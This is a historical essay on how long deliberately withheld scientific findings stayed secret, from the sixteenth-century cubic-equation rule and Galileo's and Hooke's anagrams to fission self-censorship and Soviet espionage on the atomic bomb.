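# How long deliberately withheld scientific findings stayed secret, from nuclear fission to cryptography and AI

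## What counts as withholding a finding, and when does a secret end?

A withheld finding is a scientific result, method or artefact that its holder could publish but does not, by choice or under orders. Algebraists in Renaissance Italy guarded their solutions to equations, nuclear physicists held back papers on fission at the start of the Second World War, intelligence agencies built up decades of unpublished cryptography, and AI companies now train models that they do not release. The holder's exclusive period is the time from the finding until someone outside the holder's circle also has it. Historians can measure this period for only a small and unusual sample of cases, and even then its length depends on what they count as the end.

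### Four ways of keeping a finding back

Self-censorship is scientists' own decision to withhold findings. The historian of science Shapin (2021) recounts in *Loose Talk* that in the late 1930s, the physicists who saw that a chain reaction in uranium was possible tried to keep some of their results quiet, although no law required them to. Such an arrangement depends on consent, so a single scientist who disagrees can end it by publishing.

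A government classifies information when it legally restricts who may know it. The United States went furthest with the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which restricted all data on making or using atomic weapons and on producing their fuel, no matter who had worked it out or where. Lawyers and historians came to call such knowledge "born secret". Anyone who passed it on intending to harm the country could be sentenced to life imprisonment or death.

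Companies and individuals keep commercial secrets because the findings earn them money, and Shapin notes that capitalist states have long accepted this as legitimate. Unlike a weapons laboratory, the seller of a product has to protect a finding from customers, including competitors, who can buy the product and study it.

A moratorium is an agreement to pause certain research. Nobody has a result yet, so there is nothing to steal or leak. The pause ends when anyone does the work. Recent appeals not to build mirror-image bacteria are calls for a moratorium.

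One kind of withholding can turn into another. The physicists' voluntary silence became military secrecy once the US Army took charge of the bomb project in 1942.

### What the holder keeps back

The most basic finding that can be withheld is that something is possible. According to Shapin, the biggest atomic secret was out as soon as the United States destroyed Hiroshima, because every government then knew that a bomb could work and that a country with the same knowledge and resources could make one. An existence signal is anything that lets outsiders learn that a solution exists without giving them the solution, such as an explosion, a boast, or a sudden halt in journal publications.

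The method is the recipe, such as an equation, a design or an algorithm. Methods can be very short. Alex Wellerstein, whose history of American nuclear secrecy Shapin reviewed, remarks that someone could have given away the central idea of the hydrogen bomb on the back of a napkin.

An artefact is the thing made, such as refined uranium, a virus in a freezer, or the file of learned parameters that makes up an AI model. Bulk protects some artefacts. In 1946 a group of American officials proposed controlling uranium instead of ideas, which Wellerstein says was attractive because facts and plans are easy to move and hide, while thousands of tons of ore are not. A model file lacks this protection because a thief can copy it.

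Tacit knowledge is practical skill that people learn by doing and that written instructions do not convey. In the 1940s, the philosopher Gilbert Ryle called it "knowing-how" and argued that nobody can derive it from "knowing-that", or knowledge of facts. Winston Churchill made much the same point to the House of Commons in November 1945, when he said that the secret the Americans ought to keep was their practical production methods. If he was right, a stolen formula saves a rival less time than it seems to.

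### Four dates on which a secret can end

A rival may obtain the finding through theft, carelessness or a confidant who talks. An outsider may rediscover it without access to the holder's work. The public may learn of it, and the holder may admit to having had it.

These dates matter to different people. A general wants to know when the enemy had the design, and a bank that relies on a cipher wants to know when anyone could first break it. A historian can often date only the holder's admission. The holder may never notice when a rival succeeds, because a stolen copy leaves the original in place. The dates can also be far apart. GCHQ, the British signals-intelligence agency, acknowledged its work on public-key cryptography about two decades after outsiders had published the same ideas.

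### The cubic equation

An episode from sixteenth-century algebra has all of these dates, and most of them are firm. Mathematicians had looked since antiquity for a general rule to solve cubic equations, those containing the cube of the unknown. In 1494 the friar Luca Pacioli declared in an influential textbook that the methods of the day could not produce one. Within about twenty years Scipione del Ferro, a lecturer at Bologna, had a rule for equations of the form x³ + px = q, with p and q positive.

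In modern notation, the rule for solving x³ + px = q is to find two numbers, u and v, whose difference is q and whose product is (p/3)³. The solution is the cube root of u minus the cube root of v. Janson (2010), in *Roots of polynomials of degrees 3 and 4*, gives an example from the period, x³ + 6x = 20. Here u and v must differ by 20 and multiply to 8, which makes them √108 + 10 and √108 − 10. Their cube roots are √3 + 1 and √3 − 1, which differ by 2, so x = 2. This checks, since 8 + 12 = 20. The whole secret fits in a few lines and requires no apparatus and hardly any tacit knowledge.

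Del Ferro had a good commercial reason to keep his rule secret. Ekert (2008), in *Complex and Unpredictable Cardano*, describes a profession without tenure, in which rivals could challenge a scholar to a public contest at any time and jobs depended on the result. By custom, contestants set only problems they could solve themselves. A scholar with a secret rule could therefore set fair problems that no opponent could solve.

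Del Ferro told a few people. In the usual story, he confided only in a student, Antonio Maria Fior, on his deathbed in 1526, but MacTutor's *Scipione del Ferro* says others knew too. He had also written the rule in a notebook, which passed to his son-in-law, Annibale della Nave.

Fior told people he could solve cubics, and early in 1535 he entered a contest with Niccolò Tartaglia, a self-taught mathematics teacher in Venice. Each man set the other thirty problems, to be answered within forty or fifty days. All of Fior's problems were cubics of the type del Ferro had solved. Tartaglia later wrote that Fior trusted Pacioli's verdict and thought nobody could find the rule (translated in MacTutor's *Tartaglia versus Cardan*). Tartaglia found it on 12 February 1535, eight days before the deadline, and solved all thirty problems in two hours.

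Fior's boast was an existence signal, and it appears to have been a powerful one. No outsider had found the rule in some twenty years, but Tartaglia, who had heard that it existed, found it within weeks of receiving the problems. The evidence that the boast helped him is weaker than these dates suggest, because he had been working on cubics since about 1530 and the dates come from a book he published in 1546, during a furious quarrel about credit.

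In January 1539 Girolamo Cardano, a physician and mathematician in Milan, asked Tartaglia for the rule. Tartaglia refused, and at first would not send his solved problems either, because he thought Cardano would "at once understand the rule" from a single worked case. On 25 March he gave in and recited the rule in verse. Tartaglia wrote that Cardano had first sworn on the Gospels never to publish it. Cardano's assistant, Lodovico Ferrari, who was present, swore that there was no oath, and Ekert does not decide between the two accounts.

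Cardano and Ferrari soon worked out all thirteen types of cubic that mathematicians then distinguished, and in 1541 Ferrari solved the quartic, the equation with a fourth power. These results grew out of Tartaglia's rule, so according to Quanta Magazine (2022), Cardano could not print them without breaking his oath. Tartaglia had his own reasons for not publishing. According to MacTutor's *Niccoló Tartaglia and how to solve Cubic Equations*, he could not solve the types with a squared term and did not know what to do when the rule produced square roots of negative numbers.

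In Bologna, Nave showed Cardano and Ferrari del Ferro's old notebook. Cardano decided that Tartaglia had no right to keep secret a rule that del Ferro had found first, and he published everything in *Ars Magna* in 1545, crediting both del Ferro and Tartaglia. Museo Galileo's *Niccolò Tartaglia* records that Tartaglia disclosed the formula himself a year later.

The sources disagree by a decade about when del Ferro's secret began, and Masotti traces both dates in *Ferro (or Ferreo, Dal Ferro, Del Ferro), Scipione*. Cardano wrote in 1545 that del Ferro had made the discovery almost thirty years before, which points to about 1515. According to Tartaglia, Fior said in 1535 that he had learned the secret thirty years earlier, which points to about 1505 and would also contradict the deathbed story. The later date seems safer, because Cardano had seen del Ferro's notebook, while the earlier date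 rests on a rival's boast, reported secondhand. The table uses 1515; using Fior's date would add ten years to the middle column.

| How the secret ended | Del Ferro's rule, from about 1515 | Tartaglia's rule, from February 1535 |
|---|---|---|
| A rival obtains it | 1542 or 1543, Cardano sees the notebook: 27 or 28 years | March 1539, Cardano hears the verse: 4 years |
| An outsider rediscovers it | February 1535, Tartaglia: 20 years | No known case |
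| The public learns it | 1545, *Ars Magna*: 30 years | 1545, *Ars Magna*: 10 years |
| The holder admits it | Never; del Ferro died in 1526 | 1546, Tartaglia's own book: 11 years |

In the strict sense, del Ferro's exclusive period was the twenty years until Tartaglia rediscovered the rule. The four-year figure for Tartaglia overstates his exclusive period, because Fior and Nave knew the rule throughout.

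### Anagrams

Seventeenth-century natural philosophers worried more about losing credit than about losing contests. Biagioli (2012), in *From ciphers to confidentiality*, argues that much of their apparent secretiveness was self-protection, since anyone who sent a discovery to a printer or a learned society risked losing credit for it on the way. One remedy was to write the finding as a short sentence, scramble the letters into an anagram and send it to colleagues. If someone else later announced the same finding, the discoverer unscrambled the letters and claimed priority.

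Galileo hid two findings in anagrams in 1610. In August he sent out the scrambled letters of a Latin sentence saying that Saturn, the highest planet, was triple (his telescope could not resolve the ring). Before he gave the solution on 13 November, the astronomer Johannes Kepler rearranged the letters into a message about two moons of Mars. Galileo sent out a second anagram, on the phases of Venus, on 11 December and gave its solution only three weeks later, on 1 January.

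Robert Hooke, the Royal Society's curator of experiments, printed four discoveries as anagrams in October 1675. One read "ceiiinosssttuu", for *ut tensio sic vis*, "as the extension, so the force", which is now Hooke's law of springs. Those fourteen letters can be ordered in about 600 million ways, but a reader who has the sentence can check it against the anagram in a minute. Hachette Learning's *Robert Hooke* dates his published work on springs to 1678, three years later. Another anagram described the ideal shape of an arch. Hooke never published its solution. His executor supplied it after Hooke's death in 1703, according to Quantum Frontiers' *The enigma of Robert Hooke*.

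A discoverer who publishes an anagram admits to having a finding well before anyone learns what it is, which reverses the usual order of events. Biagioli likens this to a modern cryptographic commitment, in which one party in effect hands over a locked safe and keeps the key. Some people used anagrams for reasons other than credit. The British Society for the History of Mathematics' *Scientific Challenges and Encryption of Discoveries in the 17th Century Rational Mechanics* mentions that the thirteenth-century friar Roger Bacon used them to conceal findings he thought dangerous, including a recipe for gunpowder.

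### Why the known cases are a skewed sample

Nobody can count the secrets that never came out, so the known cases make secrecy look shorter-lived than it was. Del Ferro's secret could easily have disappeared too. Masotti knows of no surviving work by him, printed or manuscript, and his notebook is lost. If he had told no one, histories of algebra would name Tartaglia as the discoverer and record no secret before 1535.

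Secrets that failed quickly are also missing from the record, which has the opposite effect of making secrets seem to last longer than they did. If a scientist withholds a result for three weeks and a competitor then publishes it, the episode looks like ordinary delay. We know that Galileo withheld his finding about Venus for three weeks only because his letters survive. Records of government secrets are also more likely to survive than those of company secrets, because agencies must preserve their classified files, which historians can eventually request, whereas a company that drops a project may throw its papers away. No one knows the net effect of these biases.

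The closest thing to a full register of withheld findings is the collection of sealed envelopes at the Académie des sciences in Paris. Since 1735 the academy has accepted envelopes from people who want to establish the date of a discovery without publishing it, and by 1983 it had received more than 16,000. Under its *Règlement des plis cachetés* (2004), the depositor may have an envelope opened at any time, and the academy opens it once at least a hundred years have passed. The date of deposit is certain whether or not anything came of the idea. But a closed envelope does not prove that its contents are still secret, since they may have been published elsewhere long ago.

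Envelopes that are still shut, like official secrets that still hold, give only a minimum length of secrecy, and how they are counted changes the result. Suppose that three of five secrets ended after 5, 10 and 30 years and the other two are still intact after 40. Leaving out the intact pair gives an average of 15 years. Counting them as though they had ended today gives 25, which is still too low because both are continuing. The median is more reliable. It is 30 years however long the last two continue, since both have already lasted longer than that.

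## How long did physicists keep fission research quiet, and did it matter?

Physicists voluntarily tried twice to keep fission research quiet. In the spring of 1939 a group around Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee in New York, held back two papers for about a month and then gave up. In June 1940 American physicists began a second attempt, which kept almost everything important out of the journals until after the war. But physicists abroad had already made some of the same findings or soon did, and at least one Soviet physicist guessed from the lack of published papers that the West was building a bomb.

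### The number worth hiding

A neutron that strikes a uranium nucleus can split it, releasing energy and a few new neutrons. This process is called fission. The average number of these new neutrons that go on to split another nucleus is called k, so one fission leads to kⁿ fissions in the nth generation. If k is greater than 1, the number of fissions grows with every generation in a chain reaction. With k = 2, the eightieth generation contains about 10²⁴ fissions, enough to use up roughly half a kilogram of uranium. If k is below 1, the reaction dies out. Some neutrons always escape or are absorbed without causing fission, so k is smaller than the number of neutrons each fission releases. If fission released only one neutron, no arrangement of uranium could sustain a chain reaction.

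Fission was public knowledge by the end of January 1939, and Badash, Hodes and Tiddens (1986), in *Nuclear Fission*, describe the idea of a fission bomb as common knowledge that year. Nobody yet knew how many neutrons each fission released. This was hard to measure because an experimenter had to bombard uranium with neutrons and then pick out the few new ones. The historian Spencer Weart, in *Scientists with a secret* (1976), gives the true value as about 2.5 and notes that only two groups, in Paris and New York, were doing this kind of experiment.

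### Szilard's first campaign

Szilard began thinking about chain reactions in 1933, five years before anyone discovered fission. He patented the idea and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret, warning of explosives "very many thousand times more powerful than ordinary bombs". Bernstein's *Secrets* dates the grant to 1936. The secret patent protected very little, because the mechanisms Szilard had in mind did not work. In December 1938 he asked the Admiralty to drop it, but reversed himself a month later when he heard about fission.

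In 1935 he had also proposed that nuclear physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only with one another. The leading British physicists were unenthusiastic because they thought his chain reaction unworkable, suspected him of wanting money from the patent, and found secrecy in science alien.

When the news of fission reached New York, Szilard took his worry to Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, who had just fled Fascist Italy. Fermi answered, "Nuts!" Szilard later recalled that both men wanted to be conservative, but Fermi thought that meant playing down the possibility of a chain reaction, while Szilard thought it meant assuming one would happen and taking precautions.

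On 2 February 1939 Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, who led the Paris group. He explained that if fission released more than one neutron, a chain reaction and "extremely dangerous" bombs might follow, and that some physicists in New York were discussing whether to stop publication. He said he would cable if they decided on anything. Two days later Fermi wrote to Joliot, describing his own fission work and asking for help for another Italian refugee, but he did not mention secrecy. No cable came, and the French decided that Szilard's group had probably dropped the idea.

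On 3 March Szilard and Walter Zinn detected the neutrons at Columbia, and Fermi's team confirmed them with a different experiment. The two teams sent their papers to the *Physical Review* on 16 March, the day after German troops marched into what remained of Czechoslovakia. Three days later Szilard and another Hungarian refugee, Edward Teller, persuaded Fermi to delay publication. He disliked the idea but said he would go along with the majority, and he arranged for the journal to hold the papers.

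Then they learned that Joliot and his colleagues Hans Halban and Lew Kowarski had announced in *Nature* on 18 March that fission releases neutrons. Fermi thought there was no longer a secret to keep. Szilard replied that the number of neutrons released per fission was still unpublished, and that if the Americans stayed silent, Joliot would have to do the same, because otherwise they could read his results without sharing their own. They left the decision to George Pegram, who headed the physics department.

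While Pegram thought it over, Szilard's friends worked out most of an agreement. On 31 March the Austrian physicist Victor Weisskopf cabled Halban with a scheme to keep results secret while preserving credit for them. Physicists would keep sending papers to journals, which would record the dates but delay printing, and laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Patrick Blackett in Manchester agreed to help, and the organisers expected *Nature* and the Royal Society to cooperate. Niels Bohr went along despite his doubts. A rival group in Washington promised to hold back future papers, and the editor of the *Physical Review* was part of the plan.

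Joliot refused, cabling around 5 April that the proposal was very reasonable but came too late. When Szilard pressed him, he replied that he favored publishing now. On 7 April his group sent *Nature* an estimate of between three and four neutrons per fission, which the journal printed on 22 April. Pegram, who did not know how many people Szilard had won over, decided that secrecy was hopeless. The Columbia papers came out on 15 April, thirty days after submission. Only Columbia had known that fission releases neutrons for an even shorter time, at most the fifteen days from 3 to 18 March.

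### Joliot's reasons

In a letter of 19 April 1939, Joliot explained the refusal to Szilard. He said he had been among the first to understand the case for delay and that he supported an agreement in principle. But scientific journals and newspapers, in France and abroad, had already clearly described what fission could mean for energy, he wrote, and an agreement could work only if it covered every laboratory capable of the research. Szilard could never meet that condition, because his whole purpose was to leave out the German laboratories.

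Weart collected further reasons that Joliot's colleagues later recalled. Joliot believed in the international fellowship of scientists. The team doubted that everyone would keep to an unprecedented pact that, as far as they knew, two refugees on the fringes of Columbia were promoting. A request from Fermi or Bohr might have carried more weight. The team also worried that if others published first, they might lose the money they needed to develop nuclear power, which they thought was much nearer than a bomb. They were right about the kind of bomb they had in mind, one made of tons of natural uranium, because it could not be built. They also doubted that manuscripts passing between four countries could be kept from the Germans and Soviets.

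One of their reasons, that the important facts were already leaking out in America, rested on a mistake. Science Service, an American news service, had reported on 24 February that the Washington group had seen neutrons from uranium, and in March it wrongly described the French result as confirming that work. The Washington neutrons came from radioactive fragments some seconds after fission and were too few to matter for a chain reaction, as Szilard tried to explain by cable. Smyth, in *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the official American account of 1945, also traces the refusal to an American publication, a letter that reached the *Physical Review* before all the Americans had joined the agreement.

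Weart calls the outcome disastrous. The French estimate convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. In London, George Thomson warned his government and began experiments. In Germany, Georg Joos wrote to the Reich Ministry of Education, and Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth wrote to the War Office. Official research programmes followed in both countries, and the French news may have stirred Soviet physicists as well. The estimate was too high and made a chain reaction look easier than it was, while Columbia's figure of about two made it look barely possible.

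It is harder to say how much of this a French silence would have prevented. Both German letters went out in April, so the 22 April estimate could have prompted them only if they were written within about a week. The Germans already knew from the March note that fission releases neutrons. Harteck later gave a more mundane motive, that nobody was funding research and the army might. A French silence would probably have delayed the Germans by some weeks or months, but capable physicists could still have measured the number of neutrons on their own.

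### The second attempt, 1940

On 5 July 1939 Szilard wrote to Joliot that the really dangerous questions had not yet come up, and that physicists might still form "a sort of second line of defense". When war broke out in September, scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission, while those in the United States and the Soviet Union continued much as before. Szilard noticed the missing papers. In April 1940 he drafted letters to Joliot that raised the question of withholding publication again, because of reports that Germany was blocking publications on uranium and working on it in secret.

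The American government had set up a small uranium committee after Albert Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt in August 1939, but as late as 27 April 1940 the only help Szilard could get from it was an admiral's suggestion that the physicists censor themselves. In February he had sent the *Physical Review* a long paper concluding that a reactor made of uranium and carbon would probably work, and had asked the journal not to print it until further notice. He also used the paper to put pressure on the government. Einstein wrote to one of Roosevelt's advisers that it would appear unless someone held it up, and the adviser passed the letter on to the president. In late April Szilard persuaded Herbert Anderson, Fermi's graduate student, to hold back his doctoral thesis, which was already in proof.

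The next finding concerned moderators. A reactor running on natural uranium needs a moderator to slow neutrons down so that they split uranium more readily, but the moderator must not absorb many neutrons itself. In April 1940 Anderson and Fermi measured carbon's neutron absorption and found it very low. Szilard asked Fermi not to publish the value, and Fermi lost his temper. Pegram, who had allowed the 1939 papers to be published, now sided with Szilard and asked Fermi to keep the result secret, which he did.

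In late May Louis Turner of Princeton sent Szilard a paper on U238, the common form of uranium, which does not sustain a chain reaction. Turner argued that U238 in a reactor would absorb neutrons and turn by steps into a new element, later named plutonium, which should itself undergo fission. Szilard answered that his own paper was secret, implying that an official effort was under way, though there was hardly any. Turner asked the *Physical Review* to delay his paper, which it printed in 1946.

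Despite the effort to keep such work quiet, the *Physical Review* published another letter on 15 June. In it, Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson of Berkeley reported that uranium bombarded with neutrons produces neptunium, the first step on Turner's route to plutonium. They were studying elements heavier than uranium and had not connected their work with bombs. Physicists as far away as Britain protested its publication.

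The protests helped Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin organise the secrecy. He had recently joined a division of the National Research Council, a scientific advisory body, and he used it to propose a censorship committee. Smyth dates the proposal to April 1940, and Weart dates it to about the beginning of June. Breit ran the subcommittee on uranium. Editors sent him papers they were unsure about publishing, and he posted them to the members and told the editors the members' decision. Within a few weeks the committee controlled everything American physicists published on fission, though no law required anyone to comply. Ernest Lawrence, who ran the Berkeley laboratory, wrote to Breit that he would have opposed such a plan six months earlier.

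Several things had changed since Joliot's refusal. The German army was overrunning France. Breit needed the consent of editors in only one country, while Szilard had needed the consent of physicists in four. Breit also promised that the papers would eventually appear with their original dates and an acknowledgement of the authors' public spirit, so a physicist who kept quiet could still hope for credit. Szilard had also worried about credit, and had suggested paying young physicists extra because they had no reputation yet and gave up more by not publishing.

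The plutonium papers show how the arrangement worked. Glenn Seaborg's group at Berkeley discovered the element in the winter of 1940–41. The *Physical Review* received the group's first two letters on 28 January and 7 March 1941 and printed them in April 1946. A third, on plutonium's properties, arrived on 29 May 1941 and appeared in October 1946. According to the note printed with it, which Bernstein reproduces, the authors voluntarily withheld the letter until the end of the war and then changed the text somewhat to meet declassification rules. All three letters were published a little over five years after the journal received them. The public had already learned about plutonium from Smyth's report, so publication mainly gave the authors credit.

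### What physicists abroad worked out for themselves

A paper can go unpublished for five years while other physicists reach the same results much sooner. In his list of unpublished discoveries, Weart also credits groups in France, Germany and the Soviet Union with the central result of Szilard's reactor paper, that a reactor would work given a suitable moderator. Werner Heisenberg had reported much the same to the German army in December 1939, two months before Szilard finished his paper. Turner's idea did not stay exclusive for much longer. In July 1940 the German physicist Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker told the army that a reactor could turn U238 into a new element usable as an explosive.

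In 1940, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists at the University of Birmingham, calculated how much U235, the rare form of uranium that fissions easily, a bomb would need. Most physicists had assumed a bomb would take tons of natural uranium, but Frisch and Peierls found that kilograms of nearly pure U235 would be enough. They reported this in a memorandum to the British government instead of submitting it to a journal. The government set up a committee of physicists, known as MAUD, to check the result, and in July 1941 the committee reported that a bomb was feasible with about twenty-five pounds of U235. Byers (2002), in *Fermi and Szilard*, dates the start of the Anglo-American bomb project to late 1941, after the physicist Mark Oliphant had alerted American colleagues to the memorandum.

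Part of the reasoning was already public. Peierls had published a general method for calculating the critical mass, the smallest amount of material that sustains a chain reaction. He wrote in his memoirs that he had wondered whether to publish it. The historian David Holloway says in *David Holloway's Interview* (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, 2018) that the Soviet physicists Yakov Zeldovich and Yulii Khariton relied heavily on that paper. By 1941 they had calculated a critical mass of ten kilograms for a bomb. They did not publish either, because Germany invaded in June and the work stopped.

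| Finding | When the holder had it | When an outsider is known to have had it | Exclusive period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fission releases neutrons | March 1939, New York | March 1939, Paris | 15 days at most |
| A reactor can work with a suitable moderator | February 1940, Szilard's paper | December 1939, Heisenberg's report | None |
| Reactors can turn U238 into a bomb material | May 1940, Turner | July 1940, von Weizsäcker | About 2 months |
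| A bomb needs only kilograms of U235 | Spring 1940, Frisch and Peierls | By June 1941, Zeldovich and Khariton | About a year |

All but the first of these results are theoretical, and a good physicist could derive them from the published literature without doing experiments. Measurements on tons of graphite, or on an element nobody else had made, were harder to repeat.

### Did the carbon secret mislead Germany?

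Weart's strongest claim for the silence concerns Fermi's unpublished measurement of neutron absorption in carbon. German physicists made their own measurement, wrongly concluded that carbon absorbs too many neutrons, and turned to heavy water, which they never got enough of. Weart writes that if Fermi had published, the course of the war might conceivably have been different.

Walther Bothe and Peter Jensen made the German measurement in Heidelberg in January 1941. They built a sphere 110 centimetres across from Siemens electrographite, probably the purest carbon available in bulk, surrounded it with water and put a neutron source in the middle. From the way the neutrons thinned out, they calculated the diffusion length, which is roughly how far slow neutrons travel before something absorbs them. They got 36 centimetres, whereas Heisenberg's figures had predicted 61.

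A short diffusion length means high absorption, according to the formula

σₐ = 1 / (3N²σₛL²)

where N is the number of atoms per unit volume, σₛ measures how readily carbon deflects neutrons, and σₐ how readily the graphite absorbs them. Bothe's figures gave 9.2 millibarns for the graphite (a millibarn is 10⁻²⁷ square centimetres, and lower is better). To find how much of this came from impurities, he burned some graphite and measured the ash, which accounted for 1.7. That left 7.5, give or take 1, for carbon itself. Another German physicist, Karl-Heinz Höcker, had calculated that a carbon reactor could not multiply neutrons at all above 7.8. Bothe concluded that carbon was hardly usable.

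After the war Heisenberg blamed the error in Bothe's measurement on air between the graphite blocks. Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024), in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, simulated the experiment with modern data and rejected that explanation, since even one per cent of air would have more than doubled the absorption. They found two other errors. Bothe used a value for the scattering cross-section (σₛ) from Heisenberg that was about a fifth too low, though Fermi's team used nearly the same value. The graphite also contained boron, which absorbs neutrons very strongly. Some of the boron escaped as vapour when Bothe burned his sample, so he attributed its absorption to the carbon.

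Fermi nearly made the same mistake. In the same month he burned some American graphite and found less than half the boron absorption he expected. Szilard suspected that boron was escaping during the burning. A physicist at National Carbon, the company that had measured the boron in the sample, thought this unlikely, for much the same reason as Bothe. Columbia kept working on graphite after the January tests, although Szilard wrote in February that heavy water and beryllium looked more promising. *Revisiting the failure of Germany's wartime nuclear program*, a summary for general readers from EPJ H, therefore overstates the tests' effect on Fermi when it says they dissuaded both him and Bothe from graphite.

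German records also show that the physicists knew about impurities. In March 1940 Joos warned the army that boron was the most dangerous one, that one part in a million was just about tolerable, and that heating did not remove it. In the spring of 1941 his colleague Wilhelm Hanle found about seven boron atoms per million in the Siemens graphite. The army acknowledged the boron in a review of February 1942 but still ruled out carbon, because purifying it further was "practically impossible".

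Fermi's secret value was 3.0 millibarns, the same figure Heisenberg had been assuming since December 1939. Park and colleagues think Fermi reached it largely through experimental error, and when his team repeated the measurement in 1942, they got 4.9. Publishing the first value would still have given the Germans good reason to suspect Bothe's graphite, because his measured value was so much higher. But Hanle gave them good reason to suspect it within months, and that did not lead them to make cleaner graphite.

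The Americans made their pure graphite using an unusually pure petroleum coke from Pennsylvania, hotter furnaces and the highest wartime production priority. The planned reactor needed about 250 tons. Germany had lost its imports of American petroleum coke in January 1940 and was short of coke even for steel. However, a Siemens manager told Heisenberg in 1947 that the firm could have supplied some purer graphite in 1940. He meant a small quantity, perhaps enough to correct Bothe's measurement but far too little for a reactor. Secrecy about carbon therefore probably did little to set Germany back.

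Germany's own secrecy may have done as much harm. The army passed reports only to those it thought needed them, and Bothe apparently never learned directly of Hanle's results. If he had combined them with the better value of σₛ that he used in 1944, he could have calculated 5.0 millibarns for carbon, almost exactly the later American figure. The American silence may also have misled the British. Halban and Kowarski took their preference for heavy water to England when France fell, and Weart notes that the British followed them and regarded carbon as an unlikely choice.

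### What Flerov read in the silence

In 1940 the Soviet physicists Georgy Flerov and Konstantin Petrzhak discovered that uranium nuclei sometimes split without being struck by a neutron. They announced it in the *Physical Review*, and no American responded. Ptak, a bookseller who writes about the history of science, quotes the Soviet physicist Igor Golovin as saying that the silence helped convince the Soviets that America was working on a bomb. The remark comes third-hand, through a book by the American physicist Herbert York.

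Flerov's own inference has better support. In 1942, by then a lieutenant, he noticed that articles on nuclear physics had disappeared from recent foreign journals, according to Scientific Russia's anniversary notice, *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*. He concluded that Western scientists were secretly building a nuclear weapon. This is a pure existence signal, since the journals gave him no technical information. The signal was ambiguous, however. Smyth observes that war work of all kinds soon left American physicists with few papers to submit, so some of the gap would have appeared without censorship.

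Flerov first wrote to Igor Kurchatov, his former supervisor, enclosing pages of calculations. When he got no answer, he wrote to Stalin, urging the Soviet Union to resume the work. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Georgy Flerov* says it is unclear whether Stalin ever saw the letter.

Holloway gives much more weight to espionage. The MAUD report reached Moscow in October 1941, but nobody acted on it. The German army was approaching the city, and the secret-police chief, Lavrentiy Beria, suspected a trap. Stalin ordered a research project on 28 September 1942, after information about German work had arrived by another route, and the physicist Abram Ioffe drafted the order. Kurchatov saw the MAUD report that autumn and judged a bomb much more feasible than Soviet physicists had thought. Flerov came back from the front in 1943, once intelligence had confirmed that the West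 was working on a bomb. Stalin could have learned at most from Flerov's letter that a Western project existed, whereas Soviet physicists also learned from the MAUD report how much uranium a bomb would need and roughly how long it would take to build.

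## How long did the atomic and hydrogen bomb secrets last?

By June 1945, a month before the United States tested a plutonium bomb, Soviet intelligence had a detailed description of the design. The Soviet Union did not explode a copy until August 1949. The central idea of the hydrogen bomb stayed secret longer. American physicists came up with it in March 1951, Soviet physicists reached it about three years later, and the American public could not read about it until 1979.

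### What the spies delivered

The Manhattan Project, the American-led programme that built the first atomic bombs, employed roughly half a million people during the war, according to the Los Angeles Review of Books. Harry Truman had looked into rumours of it while in Congress, but he did not learn about the bomb until twelve days after he became president, and Stalin already knew more about it than he did.

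The most valuable spy was Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist and communist who had fled to Britain. He was passing secrets to Moscow by 1942, and in 1944 he joined the British team at Los Alamos, the project's weapons laboratory. He described the plutonium bomb in detail in June 1945, according to The New York Review of Books. The historian David Holloway told the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History that Moscow also learned of a troublesome property of plutonium, which Soviet physicists could not have measured because they had no plutonium. Yulii Khariton, who ran the Soviet weapons laboratory, told Holloway that he and Igor Kurchatov chose to copy the American design because they were under pressure to build a bomb quickly.

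For years, though, Stalin's government did little with what it had stolen. In September 1944 Kurchatov wrote to Beria that other countries had assembled scientific and engineering power on a scale never before seen, while the Soviet effort remained "completely unsatisfactory". In May 1945 the two men asked for only about 400 more people for Kurchatov's laboratory. Hiroshima then showed publicly that the bomb worked, which moved Stalin far more than nearly four years of secret reports had. Two weeks after the city's destruction, he signed a decree that turned the work into a crash programme. By 1951 it employed more than 600,000 people, about half of them finding and mining uranium.

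Kurchatov could not tell most of his scientists where his information came from. He suggested ideas in seminars as promising lines of research, and his colleagues came to admire his intuition. Khariton's team knew of Fuchs's description but checked everything in it because they could not be sure it was reliable. Soviet physicists therefore repeated much of the work that the stolen documents might have spared them.

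### How much time the theft saved

In November 1950 Gordon Dean, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that had taken over the American programme, said that Fuchs had sped up the Soviet bomb by one to two years. A newspaper reported his remarks under the headline *Great Help Given Russia by British Spy*. *The H-Bomb* (Hirsch and Mathews, 1990) repeats this range. *Stalin & the Bomb* (1995), a Carnegie Quarterly article about Holloway's history, estimates that without espionage the Soviets would have had a bomb in 1951 or 1952, which implies that spying saved them roughly two to three years.

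These estimates are hard to test, because the date of the Soviet bomb depended on uranium as well as on knowledge. In August 1945 the Soviet Union did not know where it would get enough uranium. According to Gordin's *How Long Until Armageddon?*, Leslie Groves, the general in charge of the Manhattan Project, had quietly arranged for the Western allies to control 97 per cent of the world's known supply. Khariton found a hundred tons of uranium oxide hidden in a German town, which Kurchatov reckoned saved the Soviets a year on their first experimental reactor. That reactor started in December 1946, four years after Fermi's. Kurchatov had originally promised a bomb in 1947, but a larger reactor did not begin making plutonium until June 1948, and it then broke down badly enough to need a long shutdown.

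Stolen drawings could help the Soviets avoid mistakes and ensure that the rest of the bomb was ready when the plutonium arrived, but they could not shorten the search for uranium ore. If the lack of uranium held up the whole project, the time saved by spying may be towards the lower end of the estimates.

American forecasts from before 1949 offer a rough check on historians' estimates of when the Soviets would have built a bomb without spies, since none explicitly allowed for spying. In 1946 the physicists Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz guessed that the Soviets would need five years, until about 1951. The CIA's history of its own failure quotes an October 1946 estimate of between 1950 and 1953. Groves, who knew about the uranium, told the Senate in November 1945 that the Soviets would probably need fifteen to twenty years if they worked in complete secrecy. Bethe and Seitz's date is nearly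 the same as the one historians now give. Some of this agreement may be luck. Gordin points out that people went on saying "five years" in 1945, 1947 and 1949, often without specifying whether they meant a reactor, a test or a stockpile.

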